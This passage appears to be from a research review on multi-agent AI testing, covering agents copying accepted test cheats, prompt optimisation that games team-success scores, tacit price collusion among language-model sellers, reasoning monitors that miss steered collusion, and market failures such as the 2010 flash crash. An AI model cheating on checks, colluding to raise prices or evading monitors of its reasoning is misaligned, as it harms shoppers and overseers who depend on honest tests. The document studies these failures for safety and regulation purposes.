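This is weaker evidence than it first appears that models with equal scores can behave differently. The three least successful models often failed to reply in the required format, so some of their failures are not evidence about cooperation. The other two, Sol and Opus, differ by 22 points over 45 games each, but Opus's results varied considerably between batches. A quiz about payoffs is also a weak isolated test, because a model may understand what it would gain by helping and still not help.

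A more telling comparison is between Fable 5's behaviour with a scripted partner and with a live one. In the scripted version, Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour and varied how much of the team's reward the tested agent received. Fable checked its partner's list in 97.9% of the decisions where checking left it worse off. In the full game with a live partner, it checked only 26.7% of the time. The scripted version alone would have suggested that Fable was unusually helpful. But the two versions also presented the payoffs differently, so the partner may not be the reason for the change.

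### Would a planted file have caught it?

The main objection to Vaid's conclusion is that a developer could plant the shared file and test the agent alone. This would still be an isolated test, because the file can't react to the agent.

Vaid's own results support the objection. In live teams, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat. With files that Vaid had prepared, the figure for the same model was usually about 96%. The prepared files also let Vaid change one thing at a time.

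| Change to a file containing an accepted cheat | Cheated without the change | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Present the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt instead of a teammate's | 84 of 84 | 72 of 84 |
| Remove the "accepted" and "rejected" labels | 81 of 84 | 74 of 84 |
| Remove the sentence about how acceptance works | 81 of 84 | 68 of 84 |
| Add a line saying that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |

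Seeing an example of cheating seems to matter more than whether it came from a teammate. Most agents cheated even when they believed the earlier cheat was their own. An agent that works alone but keeps notes between sessions could presumably pick up the habit in the same way.

Isolated tests with a planted file can even predict some of what a team will do. Suppose an agent cheats with probability q when it has seen no cheat, and with probability s after seeing an accepted one. In a team of n agents, the probability that at least one of an agent's teammates cheats in the first round is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. If q is 7% and the team has 16 members, this is 66%. If s is 94%, about 62% of the agents will see a cheat and then cheat in the second round. The calculation assumes that agents cheat independently, which is doubtful when they all work on the same problem. It still shows how a cheating rate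 that is tolerable in one agent can become intolerable in a team, and a developer can measure both q and s without running a team.

The merging failures that Mazumder and colleagues found could probably be tested this way too. A developer could give one agent two colleagues' reports, only one of which contains the security rule, and check whether it keeps the rule when it merges them. The developer could then estimate the loss over a chain from the loss at each step. GPT-4.1 mini dropped the marked information at 16% of the steps in a chain, so if the steps are independent, 59% of it (0.84³) would survive three steps.

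A planted file works only if the developer knows what to put in it. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but those written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. A developer who made up an example would have badly underestimated the risk. Vaid took the agents' cheats from the live teams, so the isolated tests depended on an earlier interaction test.

Some of the effects also depend on the order in which agents act. When an honest teammate sent a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label yet, but 82% did if the check had already accepted it. In a prepared file, the developer decides whether the warning or the acceptance comes first, but in a working team the order depends on how quickly somebody notices the problem and how quickly the check runs. Testers therefore have to run the agents together to learn how often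 a first cheat appears, whether a warning arrives in time and how far the cheat spreads. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent.

A file also can't stand in for a counterpart that responds to the tested agent. Vaid's method works because a teammate's earlier code doesn't depend on what the agent does next. But a rival shop may change its price in response to the agent's last one, so experiments on pricing agents need a rival that reacts. Vaid's results are strong evidence against testing agents in an empty folder, but weaker evidence for testing them with live counterparts, which is more expensive and justified mainly where timing or the counterparts' reactions decide the outcome.

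### What a team's success can hide

An interaction test can also miss a property if it records only whether the team succeeded. Malenfant used a program that rewrites an agent's instructions to improve its score in the game. Muse Spark's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of cases in which it checked its partner's list fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new instructions raised team success without making the agents cooperate. The unsafe option always had the highest visible value, so the instructions told agents to choose the second highest.

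Malenfant then changed the pattern and kept the instructions. Success fell to 12.5% when an option's safety no longer depended on its value, and to zero when the unsafe option was always the one with the lowest value. Muse with its original instructions succeeded in 89.1% and 100% of these games, respectively, so the games were not too hard.

The results for Claude Opus 4.8 fit the definition by Cherep, Singh and Maes even more closely. The program produced three sets of instructions for it, and all three gave 100% team success. One set made the agents check every time, and it still worked perfectly after both changes. The other two made the agents rely on the pattern, and they failed just as Muse had. Only a record of what the agents did, or a change to the game, could reveal this difference.

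Another approach is to look for statistical signs that a group is more than a collection of separate agents. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had ten GPT-4.1 agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate or see one another's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten correct their guesses in the same way, the total overshoots, much as it did with the two voltage controllers. They do better if some change their guesses and others keep theirs.

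One of Riedl's measures compares how well the group predicts its own future with how well its members do. Let Vₜ be the group's error in round t and Xₖ,ₜ the guess of agent k, adjusted for its equal share of the target. Then

S = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁),

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. To see how S can be positive, imagine two people who each choose heads or tails at random, and an alarm that sounds a moment later if they match. Either choice alone gives no information about the alarm. Whether the two match predicts it completely, so S is one bit.

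Riedl compared the measured values with those from data shuffled to break up any coordination between agents. Of 600 runs, only about 3.5% were significant on their own, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, but a test combining all the runs was highly significant. A pattern that shows up only across hundreds of runs may be real, but a developer couldn't use it to judge a single run before release.

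The measure also provides little information about harm. When Riedl told the agents to think about what the others might do, other measures showed much more stable coordination, but the groups' success rate did not change significantly. Riedl did not compare the groups with an agent working alone, because the question was whether the groups were coordinated, not whether isolated tests had missed a failure.

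The formula has a further drawback for safety testing. It would score ten copies making the same mistake at once as the opposite of emergent, although this is one of the failures that an interaction test most needs to find. If all ten agents are identical and always make the same guess, each one predicts the group's error as well as the whole group does. The sum then counts the same information ten times, so S is minus nine times the group's own predictability.

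## What happens when pricing agents compete with each other?

Researchers have mostly tested pricing agents against live rivals because rival shops react to an agent's prices. Many have used the same simulated market, which makes their results fairly easy to compare. They can also calculate the competitive price in this market exactly, which is impossible in a real market because nobody knows the true demand.

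### The pricing game

In a Bertrand game, sellers compete by setting prices. Each seller picks a price without knowing what the others will pick. Customers then buy, and each seller sees all the prices and its own sales and profit. In the repeated version, this goes on for hundreds of periods. The sellers can't send each other messages, and nobody tells them how demand depends on price.

In most of the experiments below, the number of units that seller i sells follows a formula called logit demand:

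qᵢ = 100 × exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) / (Σⱼ exp((a − pⱼ)/μ) + 1)

Here pᵢ is the seller's price, and a is the quality of the product, set at 2 for every seller. The sum covers all the sellers, and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. The smaller μ is, the more readily customers switch sellers to save a few cents. These experiments set it at 0.25. Each unit costs $1 to make, so the seller's profit is πᵢ = (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ.

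If two shops both charge $1.473, each sells 47.1 units and earns $22.30. Neither can earn more by changing its own price alone, so this is the Nash equilibrium, which serves as the competitive benchmark. If one company owned both shops, it would charge the monopoly price of $1.925. Each shop would sell only 36.5 units but earn $33.75.

The two prices differ because a competing seller that raises its price loses both the customers who switch to its rival and those who stop buying, while a company that owns both shops loses only the second group. The competitive markup over cost is μ/(1 − s), where s is one seller's share of all potential customers, and the monopoly markup is μ/s₀, where s₀ is the share who buy nothing. With μ = 0.25, the markups are 0.25/0.529 = $0.473 and 0.25/0.270 = $0.925.

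Two separate sellers at the monopoly price would each be tempted to undercut. By dropping to $1.65, one could earn $41.15 and leave the other with $19.49. But suppose the other responds by charging the competitive price from then on. The cut then gains $7.40 once and loses $11.45 in every later period. If a seller values a dollar next period at δ dollars now, it does better to keep its price high when

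δ ≥ (41.15 − 33.75) / (41.15 − 22.30) = 0.39.

In theory, sellers that look ahead and expect retaliation can therefore keep prices high without any agreement, but they won't necessarily do so. They would have to settle on one of the many prices above $1.473 without discussing it, and economists have long doubted that people can do this reliably.

### Measuring collusion with Δ

The usual measure of the outcome is the profit gain, Δ. It compares the sellers' average profit with the two benchmarks:

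Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In one experiment described below, each seller earned $27.36 on average. This gives Δ = (27.36 − 22.30) / (33.75 − 22.30) = 0.44, so the sellers captured 44% of the extra profit available to a monopolist.

Because Δ depends on profit, it falls again when prices rise above the monopoly level and drive customers away. If both sellers charged $2.31, Δ would be only 0.15, even though shoppers would pay 57% more than the competitive price. For this reason, some of the results below look competitive if judged by Δ alone.

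### From learning algorithms to language models

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ran this game with programs that use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. Each program keeps a score for every possible price after each combination of last period's prices. It adjusts the score of the price it just charged based on the resulting profit, and occasionally tries a random price. According to Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, these programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also responded to a rival's price cut by charging low prices, then gradually raised them again over several periods.

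A real shop seemed unlikely to use such a program, because it starts by pricing at random and learns slowly. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Q-learning sellers for comparison in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, and treated learning as complete only after the preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row. Other researchers have argued that some of the high prices arise because the programs stop exploring too early, in which case those prices would result from a flaw in learning and not from a strategy.

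Language models can set prices above the competitive level without any training in the market. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods, with each agent seeing the last 100 periods and its own notes. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or price wars or revealing that the rival was a computer. They tested two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. One ended by repeating that long-run profit was the goal, and the other included the point that a lower price can increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, and the first brought profits close to the monopoly level. The main results also held in later tests with GPT-5.2.

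The agents' notes suggested that they were trying to avoid price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an earlier period, replaced an agent's notes with notes about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. The agent chose substantially higher prices. Agents also tended to respond to a rival's low price with low prices of their own for several periods, which is consistent with the theory of retaliation.

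The strength of the effect depends on the model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first version of the instructions, prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs but exceeded the monopoly level in only about 5%. With the second version, which differed by a few apparently harmless lines, the average price was below the competitive level.

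### Telling agents not to collude

An obvious remedy is to instruct the agents not to collude. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* tested this with two copies of a small, 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Riemer and colleagues ran each experiment for 300 periods and repeated it with 20 random seeds. They started the agents within five cents of the competitive price to see whether prices would stay there.

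| Model and instructions | Average price | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B: maximise profit | $1.669 | 0.44 |
| The same, and avoid collusion | $1.900 | 0.19 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | $2.068 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4: maximise profit | $1.554 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4: maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.474 | 0.00 |

With the instruction, the DeepSeek agents charged shoppers 23 cents more on average, while each seller's average profit fell from $27.36 to $24.44. Judged by Δ alone, the instruction would appear to have worked. If both sellers had charged a steady $1.90, each would have earned about $33.70, so their prices must have varied a great deal between periods, sellers or runs. The uncertainty ranges of the two average prices overlap slightly, so the size of the increase is unclear, but there is no sign that the instruction helped shoppers.

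This looks at least partly like incompetence. When Riemer and colleagues made the same model the only seller in a market and told it to maximise profit, it earned only 72% of the available profit, compared with 88% when they told it to maximise demand. The experiment shows that a firm can't rely on such an instruction to protect shoppers, but it is weaker evidence of deliberate collusion.

GPT-5.4 obeyed the instruction to avoid collusion almost perfectly. Keppo and colleagues found that the same instruction made two agents running the smaller GPT-5-mini cut their prices too far, from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost. In Garra's experiments with DeepSeek-V3.1, a warning reduced pricing above the competitive level but didn't eliminate it. A developer would have to check how a particular model responds, and a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to include the instruction.

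Other remedies had little effect on the DeepSeek agents. When Riemer and colleagues told them the government was monitoring them, Δ fell from 0.44 to 0.28, a difference within the margin of error. Δ was still 0.39 when a copy of the model acted as a regulator and imposed fines. With random changes in demand of up to 50%, which might have been expected to disrupt coordination, Δ was 0.46.

### Can investigators read it in the agents' reasoning?

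Competition law usually depends on evidence of an agreement or an intention to collude. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so investigators may be able to look for such evidence there.

To test this, Riemer and colleagues changed how collusive the agents were without changing their instructions. They compared the model's internal activity at moments that led to more collusion with its activity at moments that led to less. They then added the difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model was reasoning. This moved Δ from 0.01 to 0.78. Another copy of the model read the reasoning and put the probability that the agent was colluding at between 32% and 34% throughout. None of the seven judge models the researchers tried tracked the change correctly.

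The agents' reasoning may still have contained clues to collusion. As the agents became more collusive, Llama 3.3 70B's average suspicion score fell steadily from 7.6 to 3.2 out of 10, so the text must have changed in a way that affected the score, but in the wrong direction. A judge calibrated against known prices might do better, at least when scoring the model it was calibrated on. The judges had trouble with the kind of hidden collusion that would matter in court, but they could recognise open collusion. When agents were instructed to collude, the 7B judge's average score rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

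In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared the reasoning of nine models with their behaviour in two ways. They checked the causes and effects that agents described, such as "my rival's price affects my sales", against statistical links in the market data. They also checked whether agents that talked about competing or cooperating set prices accordingly.

GPT-5 described the causes most accurately, scoring 0.94 out of 1, but still reached a Δ of 0.56 against a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded the most, with a Δ of 0.98. It scored only 0.68 for causes, but its stated intentions closely matched its prices, and it openly described cooperating. Lee and Park found no significant relationship between Δ and accuracy about causes across the nine models, though the sample is too small to rule one out.

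They conclude, fairly, that monitoring an agent's reasoning can't be the only safeguard, though an investigator who read Sonnet's reasoning would have found the cooperation. It would be a mistake to treat accurate reasoning, like GPT-5's, as a sign that prices are competitive. Replacing GPT-4's notes changed its prices, so written reasoning does have some bearing on what agents do. An investigator can use the reasoning as a lead, but has to look at the prices to know whether shoppers are paying too much.

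### When the sellers differ

Most of these experiments put copies of one model in the same market, which may make coordination unusually easy. Keppo and colleagues tested this with agents based on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. They made some agents short-sighted by telling them to value only the current period's profit, and ran each combination ten times.

| The two sellers | Price | Above the competitive price |
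|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| One can't see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| A 32B model and a 14B model | $1.78 | 21% |
| A language model and a trained Q-learning program | $1.51 | 2% |
| The same, with the program still learning | $1.58 | 8% |

For the two Q-learning pairs, the price is the lower of the two sellers' prices in the last period, so it understates what the average shopper paid.

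The theory of retaliation predicts the first two reductions. A short-sighted seller doesn't care about being punished later, and a seller that can't see its rival's prices may not notice a cut. If the rival notices a cut with probability ρ, the condition for keeping prices high becomes

δ ≥ 7.40 / (7.40 + 11.45ρ).

With ρ = 1 the threshold is 0.39, as before, but with ρ = 0.25 it rises to 0.72. A difference in model size has no such effect. The larger model set a high price early, and the smaller one learned to follow it. However, they took more than twice as long to settle as two models of equal size.

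Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion breaks down as the number of sellers grows. They put prices at 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. However, these percentages use $1.47 as the competitive price throughout, which is right only for two sellers. The demand formula gives a competitive price of $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Measured against these, prices were 46%, 23% and 15% too high, so adding sellers reduced the markup but didn't eliminate it.

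Collusion between GPT-5-mini agents was also harder to disrupt. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. The markup was still 36% when one agent was short-sighted and 42% when one couldn't see its rival's past prices. Each figure comes from only five runs, but they suggest that differences between agents that nearly end collusion between weaker models may only reduce it between stronger ones.

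### Mixing models from different companies

Rival shops may well buy agents built on different companies' models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, October 2026) studied markets in which four sellers used the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Each combination of models had 20 runs of 200 periods. In this four-seller market, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05.

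| The four sellers | Δ | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 | $1.91 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 | $2.29 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | $1.51 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | $2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 |

Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model ones, but the result depended on which models met. Gemini always opened at $3.00 and Claude at $2.50. Both responded to their rivals for about 30 periods and then almost stopped changing their prices, so the price at that point tended to last. Markets with two Gemini sellers and two Claude or DeepSeek sellers started high and stayed fairly high. With one seller of each model, the others pulled the price down, and half the runs ended near the competitive level. Only this mixture still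 differed significantly from the single-model markets after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, and then on only one of two tests.

The all-GPT market shows why testers need to read Δ together with the price. The average price was almost twice the competitive level, yet Δ was below zero, which a tester could mistake for intense competition. The sellers kept moving their prices towards one another's, mostly upwards, without settling. Their notes would not have helped an investigator, because words such as "collude" appeared in only 0.1% of them, compared with 34% for DeepSeek, whose own market was far closer to competitive.

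Profits were also uneven when two copies of Gemini competed with two of DeepSeek. The Gemini sellers kept the price high, charging an average of $1.85, while the DeepSeek sellers followed at $1.79 and earned more. A regulator looking for the most profitable seller would therefore have found a follower rather than one of the sellers keeping the price high.

### The same kind of model, connected differently

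*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), another study from October, reports that even the choice of model doesn't determine whether prices end up competitive. The study used a harsher market, in which the products are identical and every customer buys from the cheaper seller. The competitive price there is close to cost. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings of older learning algorithms had competitive prices.

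Language-model agents kept prices high when they chose a price every period after seeing the full history of both sellers' prices. The researchers then built agents that saw only summaries of their own results. Every 25 periods, these agents assigned probabilities to different prices, and a program used those probabilities to draw the actual prices. When two of these agents competed, prices soon fell close to the competitive level.

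Bichler and colleagues changed the parts of this design one at a time, in a market with the logit formula. Prices stayed high when the agents chose probabilities, but fell much further when the agents couldn't see the rival's prices or were given a summary of the history. Each variant had only five runs, and the results varied widely, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. Still, a developer who tested an agent with one data feed and released it with another could easily see different market prices.

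Shops might have good reasons to adopt the second kind of agent. Against four older learning algorithms, it earned 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting them. If only one shop has such an agent, the market may therefore look competitive until the other shop gets one too.

### Evidence from German petrol stations

Field evidence supports the same conclusion. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany as they adopted pricing software. According to Lee's summary, margins rose in places with two competing stations after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. Checking the first station before its competitor adopted the software would therefore not have revealed the problem.

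The study measured prices that drivers actually paid, which no simulation can do. But it covered pricing software rather than language-model agents, and a rise in margins doesn't show how the programs brought it about. Stations that buy software may also differ from those that don't. Keppo and colleagues take the result as a hint that collusion may require similar algorithms, but Lee reports that both rivals had software, not that they had the same software.

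In other markets, a single pricing agent may be enough to raise prices, so the petrol station findings don't establish a general rule that one agent is harmless. Lee also cites Brown and MacKay (2023), who found that when only some sellers adopt faster pricing technology, prices rise for all sellers.

### What a test with no rival could have shown

Several of these researchers first tested their agents alone. Fish and colleagues used a market with one seller to choose GPT-4 for the main experiment, and Garra rejected DeepSeek-V3 because it failed in such a market. Keppo and colleagues' agent began cautiously at $1.33 to $1.50, tried prices as high as $5.00 and settled at $1.82, close to the most profitable price for a lone seller.

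Such a test shows whether an agent can follow the required format, learn from its sales and find a profitable price. The 7B DeepSeek model did poorly on it, which helps explain its strange response to the instruction not to collude. The test could also have revealed that Gemini opens at $3.00 and Claude at $2.50, since an agent chooses its first price before seeing any rival.

Testing a pricing agent alone can't measure collusion, because a lone seller has no competitive price to depart from. Its most profitable price is the monopoly price, so both benchmarks in Δ are the same and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. An agent that keeps raising its price until profit stops growing gets the top score. If two agents do this together, shoppers pay the monopoly price. An instruction not to collude can't be tested this way either, since an agent with no rival has nobody to collude with.

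A developer could go further by showing a single agent prepared price histories. These might show whether it matches, ignores or retaliates against a price cut, and the developer could use its responses to simulate a market. But the responses change as the market develops. In the first 30 periods, Lee's Gemini sellers cut their prices 51% of the time after a rival newly undercut them, but only 22% of the time in later periods. The developer would also need to know which price histories the agent will face, and these depend partly on what its rivals do.

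In Lee's experiments, Gemini sellers with the same instructions and opening price ended up charging an average of $2.29 among copies of themselves, $2.09 alongside Claude, $1.85 alongside DeepSeek and $1.45 in the market with one seller of each model.

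## What happens when trading and shopping agents share a market?

Trading and shopping agents affect one another in more ways than sellers in the pricing game do. A trader's order moves the price for everyone else, often within a second, and a consumer's shopping agent depends on how other programs rank and describe products. Automated trading has also caused large losses in real markets. Two of the best-known cases support different kinds of testing.

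### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. That September, staff from the CFTC, which regulates futures, and the SEC, which regulates shares, published their findings in *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes those findings at length and analyses trading in a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, where the trouble began.

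At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It aimed to sell 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought at first, but their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the order. After 13 minutes the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from where they had started.

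The selling rule could feed on itself. Suppose other people trade B contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading, counting the sale itself and any resales between intermediaries. Volume then settles at

V = B / (1 − 0.09m).

If nobody resells, m is 1 and volume is only 10% above B. If m is 6, volume is more than twice B, and the program sells more than twice as fast as it would at B. If m is above about 11, volume keeps growing until the program runs out of contracts or somebody stops it. A backtest can't show this because its trading volume is fixed.

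This could happen without a malfunction. The selling program followed its rule, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes as they had on the previous three days. This is close to an emergent failure, although nobody had tested the programs separately and then together.

Analysts disagree about how much the selling program contributed. The official account drew partly on an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' analysis, so the two aren't independent evidence. The data company Nanex argued that the fund never placed orders that would trade immediately, while other researchers found that half of its orders did trade immediately. A simpler check might also have helped. A reviewer reading the rule could have asked why it had no price limit and compared the size of the order with what intermediaries usually hold.

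### Knight Capital's missing update

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its software sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes. The main cause was a faulty software release, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight was updating its order-routing software for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The software ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so customer orders carrying that setting activated the old function on the eighth server.

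Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted those shares and never retested Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information didn't reach the router. As a result, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

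Knight could have found the fault by sending one test order to each server and counting the orders that came out. The test would have needed a simulated exchange to confirm the trades, but no other traders with their own strategies. Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.

Knight had released the code to a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. This gave little protection because the orders that used the new code didn't begin until 1 August. Releasing software in stages reveals a fault only if each stage uses the faulty part.

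Knight's mistake also hurt other traders. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%. But the error already existed inside one firm, so the case supports better ordinary testing and automatic limits on the orders a firm can send to the market. It is weak evidence for testing different firms' agents together.

### How a simulated asset market works

Researchers can't rerun a real crash with different traders, so they build small markets in which they know what a share is worth. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) uses a design that economists have long run with human volunteers. Each agent starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earns 5% interest a round. Each share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and after 20 rounds the experimenters buy back every share for 14.

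The fundamental value of a share, meaning what its future payments are worth, is therefore 14 throughout:

average dividend / interest rate = 0.7 / 0.05 = 14.

Holding 14 units in cash earns 0.7 in interest each round, the same as the asset's average dividend, and both the cash and the asset are worth 14 at the end. Ouyang and Sui included this calculation in the agents' instructions. Unless the dividends are unusually high, paying well above 14 can only pay off if another agent later buys at an even higher price.

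In each round, the agents submit orders stating how many shares they want to buy or sell and at what price. The market then picks the single price at which the most shares can change hands. In this invented example, buyers and sellers submit the following orders:

| Price | Shares buyers want at this price | Shares sellers offer at this price | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
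| 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 17 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The price is 15, and five shares change hands. Agents can't borrow cash or sell shares they don't own, so an agent that thinks 15 is too high can sell its four shares but can't push the price down any further. The other agents have plenty of money to push it up, since the market starts with 25 units of cash per share.

### Bubbles among language-model traders

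Ouyang and Sui tested 14 models released between 2024 and the summer of 2025. Most markets contained 20 copies of one model, while others had 24 agents split equally between two models. On average, prices rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back, as they often do with human volunteers.

Bubble size differed greatly between models. The table gives the typical distance between the price and 14, calculated as the square root of the average squared error.

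| Model | Among copies of itself | In markets shared with another model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Grok 3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 | 1.4 |

Llama 3.3 priced the shares almost perfectly when it traded only with copies of itself, but prices were less accurate when it traded with other models. A developer who tested it only with its own copies would have missed this. Mixing models often reduced the worst performers' bubbles, though sometimes only slightly.

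The best results may not mean those models trade well. For Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, the average difference in wealth between copies rounded to zero at four decimal places. If the agents had exchanged many shares, random dividends would have made some richer than others. They probably traded very little, and when there are no trades this market reports the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell.

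Testing a single agent can reveal part of the cause. The agents expected recent price rises to continue. After a 10% rise, their forecast for the next ten rounds was between 4 and 6 percentage points higher. Earlier researchers had found the same tendency when they showed ChatGPT old share prices outside any market. In a market, such forecasts lead agents to buy, which raises the price and seems to confirm the forecast.

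But a developer who found this habit in an isolated test would not have known which models cause bubbles. Ouyang and Sui report that it appeared both in models that produced large bubbles and in models with almost none. A more precise isolated test, measuring how strongly each model reacts to a price rise, might do better, but it would still have to account for speculation. During bubbles, agents wrote more often that the shares were overpriced and that they planned to sell to someone else later, a plan whose success depends on the other traders.

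Ouyang and Sui also changed the instructions of every agent in a market. Urging them all to follow price trends raised the average price from 17.0 to 22.3, while telling them to give trends less weight lowered it to 15.4. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require commercial trading agents to have instructions that discourage trend-following. The experiment supports this only when everyone complies, because it didn't test one agent with such instructions among many trend-followers.

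No people took part in these markets, and people might have bought from the agents at the wrong moment or brought prices back towards 14. Ouyang and Sui also note that many commercial trading systems learn by trial and error instead of following written instructions, so the results apply most directly to tools built on language models.

### Traders that learn to hold back

Trading programs that learn by trial and error can fail in a less visible way. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied programs with better information than the rest of the market. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes them as Q-learning programs in an endlessly repeated version of a standard trading game. In the game, some traders know something about a share's value, others buy and sell at random, and the price responds to their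 combined orders.

A simplified example shows why informed traders might gain by trading less. Two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and each share they buy raises the price by one cent.

| Shares bought | Rise in price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 400 each (competitive) | $8.00 | $1,600 each |
| 300 each | $6.00 | $1,800 each |
| 450 and 300 | $7.50 | $2,025 and $1,350 |

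Both agents earn more when each buys 300 shares than when each buys 400, but either could earn still more for a while by buying 450, which is the same incentive as in the pricing game. When each buys only 300, this harms whoever sells to them too cheaply and everyone who uses the share price as information, because the price reflects only half of the news instead of two-thirds.

Dou and colleagues found that their programs held back in this way without communicating, through two mechanisms. The first is **punishment**. The programs trade cautiously until they see a large price swing, then all trade aggressively for a time, which makes it costly for any one program to abandon caution. This happened when there was little random trading and when many investors ignored information. With little random trading, a large swing is a fairly reliable sign that somebody bought too much.

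**The second is a shared learning error**, which appeared under other conditions. Suppose a program places a large order and loses money because random traders happen to move the price against it. The program lowers its score for large orders and stops placing them, so it never learns that they are usually profitable. If every program makes the same error, they all trade cautiously and profit. "They just believed sub-optimal trading behavior as optimal," Dou told Rogelberg (2025), in *'Artificial stupidity' made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*.

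A developer could detect the learning error by testing one program alone in a market that responds to its orders. In the example, a lone informed trader does best by buying 600 shares and earning $3,600. If the program has learned to buy only 300, it earns $2,700, and the developer can see that something is wrong. When two such programs trade together, each earns $1,800, $200 more than if they competed, so a developer who judges them by profit would see the error as an improvement.

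The punishment strategy is harder to find by testing programs individually, because a lone program has no other program to punish. Testers could force one program in a group to place large orders and watch whether the others retaliate and later stop. If none retaliate, a learning error is the likelier explanation. Telling the two apart matters because better exploration during training could correct the learning error but might not stop programs that have learned to punish.

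In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financier Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling any of this collusion, asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements. The objection has some merit for the learning error, where no program responds to what another has done. But the label doesn't change the effect on prices, which a test can measure without establishing intent.

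Shared errors also weaken a common reason for trusting markets. A market can price shares well even when individual traders are naive, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that this requires the mistakes to be independent, which may not hold for traders built on the same model.

### Agents that could talk

Neither Dou and colleagues' programs nor the pricing agents could message one another. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes auctions in which three buyers and three sellers, all language models, had an optional chat channel. They traded for eight rounds. Their instructions were to maximise profit, with no suggestion that they use the chat to coordinate.

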